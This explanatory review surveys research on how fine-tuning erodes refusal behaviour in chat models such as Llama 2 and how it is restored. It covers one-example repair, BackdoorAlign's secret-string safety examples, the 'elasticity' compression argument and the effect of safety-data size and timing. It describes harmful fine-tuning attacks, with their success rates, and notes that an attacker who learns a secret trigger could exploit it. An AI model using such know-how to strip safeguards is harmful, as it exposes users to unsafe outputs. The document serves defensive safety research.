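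Careful selection of refusal examples helped but was not essential. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 95.2% of requests. Any one of three general refusals reduced this rate to 0.3% or less, while refusals about specific topics reduced it to between 0.6% (illegal activity) and 16.4% (malware).

These tests used plain requests, so they do not show whether resistance to jailbreaks also returned. After the repair, all three models in the table complied less often than they had originally, so it may have made them somewhat more inclined to refuse in general. The team's tests of knowledge, conversation and task performance would not reveal new false refusals.

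### The gradient explanation

Zhang, He and colleagues explain the repair by the direction in which a refusal pushes the weights. For each weight matrix, they calculated the gradient of the loss on a refusal and split it into independent directions with strengths σ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub> and so on, from strongest to weakest. The share of the gradient in the top *k* directions is

$$\text{CER}(k)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}$$

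The top 20 directions accounted for between 86% (Llama 2) and 95% (Qwen) of the gradient, and changing the weights along only those directions was enough to restore refusals. The strongest directions were nearly opposite to those of the gradient from harmful examples.

Some of this concentration is unsurprising, because a refusal is short and each token adds only one direction to a matrix's gradient. But the main directions for a single general refusal also overlapped strongly with those for the average of all 256, with scores from 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. If most refusals push the weights in much the same direction, training repeatedly on one of them can have much of the effect of training on the whole set.

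The team also proves that, under certain assumptions about the shape of the loss, the number of training steps depends on the number of important directions and not on the model's size. In line with this, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes.

### Mixing safety examples into the new data

A company that runs fine-tuning for customers can try to keep the model from losing refusals by adding safety examples to the customer's data. *BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 100 harmful examples and only 11 refusals. In the main version, each refusal was marked with a secret string of 150 random tokens before the system prompt. The table shows attack success rates, measured by keyword matching.

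| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful examples only | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| With 11 unmarked refusals | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| With 11 marked refusals | 3.6% | 14.9% |

The model learns to associate the string with refusing harmful requests, so the deployer has to add it to every request after training. Without it, the Llama model's rate rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. The deployer must also keep the string secret, because an attacker who knew the string could put it in harmful training examples. It took about 300 ordinary refusals without a string to match the marked examples, and these brought the rate to 4.7%.

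The 11 unmarked refusals did much less than the single refusal used for repair, probably because of timing. During mixed training, the harmful examples counteract the refusals at every pass, but a repair comes last, with no harmful examples to counteract it. Zhang, He and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on database queries. Attack success was 6.9% with marked examples, 3.3% with the loss that protects an answer's first tokens, and zero with one-example repair.

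The content of the added examples also matters. *DataRx* found that adding one poorly chosen safety example per 100 task examples can make a model less safe. People who download the weights can also fine-tune the model without using any of these methods. Li and colleagues included safety reflections in both the pretraining and tuning of their model. They protected it by mixing about 30 of its original tuning examples into the new data and changing the prompt format to trigger a reflection. Without those measures, attack success rose from zero to 20.8% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7.0% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning.

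### Why repair needs less data than teaching

One example can repair a model because the model has already learned to refuse. The fine-tuning seems to suppress that behavior without erasing it, and the example brings it back. This would also explain why the repaired Mistral model still complied with 16% to 19% of the requests. It had complied with 23.6% before the fine-tuning, so it had no stronger safety behavior to recover.

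Teaching a base model to refuse takes far more examples than restoring refusals in a chat model. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, trained the Llama 2 7B base model on 52,000 general conversations and different numbers of refusals. The model gave unsafe answers to 63.3% of the HEx-PHI requests when trained with no refusals, 21.7% with 1,000, and 3.3% with 7,774. In the other study, Meta's chat version of the same model needed only one refusal to return to zero unsafe answers. The two studies used different classifiers, but that can hardly explain a difference of thousands of examples.

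The number of examples needed to restore refusals is therefore a poor guide to how much data is needed to teach refusal initially. Wang, Li and colleagues also leave open whether their marked examples would work for the initial safety training of a base model.

Low example counts for reasoning models need the same caution. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports that three models, each trained on ten safety examples, were nearly as safe as models trained on 1,000, or safer. The paper's explanation is that the training activated knowledge the models already had. On XSTest, its models relied heavily on stock phrases from the safety data, such as "I should not answer this question", so they had partly learned a template.

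Restoring refusals is hard to separate from teaching them, because base models can already refuse to some extent. Kim and Kim got a base model to refuse most plain requests by putting a safety instruction and five worked examples in the prompt. Zhang, He and colleagues experimented only on models that had already had safety training. Training a base model and a chat model that has lost its refusals on the same single refusal example would show how much of the repair depends on that earlier training.

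### The compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to drift back toward their pretraining. They treat a language model as a text compressor. If the model gives the next token a probability *p*, an ideal code needs −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to store it, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. When a model with limited capacity compresses several datasets together, it saves the most space by fitting the largest one.

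Let *D*<sub>1</sub> be the pretraining data, *D*<sub>2</sub> the much smaller alignment data and *D*<sub>3</sub> a small amount of new data. If γ<sub>1</sub> and γ<sub>2</sub> measure how poorly the model compresses the first two, the main theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|},\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data is 100,000 times as large as the alignment data, adding a little new data worsens the fit to the alignment data roughly 100,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weak spring, which stands for the small dataset, much further than the stiff one. They call the tendency elasticity.

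The proof makes strong simplifying assumptions: there are only two kinds of token, the model fits each dataset perfectly up to some length and not at all beyond that, and the probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues consider the Pareto assumption their main theoretical limitation. A more serious problem is that the theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once. Developers train on them in sequence, and ordinary fine-tuning does not reward a model for still fitting its pretraining text.

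The experiments partly support this. In one, the team saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each version on answers generated by another. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. However, some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the earlier versions' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

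In another experiment, closer to the theorem, the team took versions of TinyLlama pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens and trained them on safe answers, then on unsafe ones. Safety fell faster at first in the versions with more pretraining, as expected from the theorem. Li and colleagues' results also fit the idea that behavior learned from more data lasts longer. Harmful fine-tuning quickly erased safety reflections that a model had learned only in tuning, but reflections it had also learned in pretraining lasted longer.

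It is harder to reconcile the argument with the finding that one example can restore refusals. If pretraining pulled a model back as strongly as the formula implies, training on one refusal should not move it away again so easily.

### Whether a larger safety set lasts longer

Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe examples started out safer but declined faster, and they scored worse after the unsafe training. This result conflicts with a literal reading of the theorem, which implies that a larger safety set should make refusals more durable because it corresponds to a stiffer spring. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the result to a stronger restoring force on models that have moved further from their pretrained state.

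Two later studies found that larger sets left models safer. Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama 2 7B models on two harmless datasets and one set of 100 harmful examples. The table shows the rate of unsafe answers. The 1,000 and 5,000 rows use randomly chosen refusals.

| Refusals in original training | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After conversation summaries | After harmful examples |
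| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% | 75.3% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% | 76.3% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% | 64.0% |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model trained with 1,000 refusals was no safer than the one trained with none. The models trained with more refusals did better mainly because their unsafe rates were lower before Alpaca. Alpaca raised the unsafe rate by about 35 percentage points for the models with 1,000 and 5,000 refusals, and by 29 points for the model with 7,774. Even the model with the most refusals responded unsafely to about a third of the requests after this harmless training.

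The choice of refusals in the set also matters. Hsiung and colleagues compared subsets of equal size and found that refusals unlike the later fine-tuning data usually survived it better than similar ones, by up to 10 percentage points. But the developer of an open model cannot know what data others will use to fine-tune it.

Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, trained Llama 3 8B on an alignment set of 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples. The largest set was half refusals and half ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 user examples, mostly math problems, with different proportions of harmful data. The last row shows a base model trained on the user data and 1,000 alignment examples at the same time.

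| Alignment examples | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000, before fine-tuning | 4.9% | 48.1% | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| 5,000, before fine-tuning | 3.3% | 22.8% | 61.7% | 71.1% |
| 10,000, before fine-tuning | 2.2% | 16.2% | 57.3% | 71.3% |
| 1,000, during fine-tuning | 0.9% | 2.0% | 4.3% | 15.7% |

Again, the larger sets left the model safer, although going from 5,000 to 10,000 examples made no difference once half of the user data was harmful. The conflict with Ji and colleagues may arise because the models in both later studies also learned from ordinary instructions, or because Ji and colleagues used an average safety score instead of a rate of unsafe answers. No study has compared models that began equally safe but had learned from different amounts of safety data. Such a comparison would show whether more safety data makes refusals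 more durable or only gives the model a safer starting point.

The timing of safety examples seems to matter more than their number. In Ham and colleagues' test, 1,000 examples added during fine-tuning protected the model much better than 10,000 added beforehand, and math accuracy was also higher. Hsiung and colleagues found a similar pattern when fine-tuning on conversation summaries. For a model originally trained on 1,000 refusals, adding safety examples equal to 3% of the new data cut the unsafe rate from 48.7% to 6.3%. A model originally trained on 7,774 refusals had an unsafe rate of 29.7% without the added examples. Only the person doing the later training can add those examples, so a developer who releases open weights has to rely on the original set.
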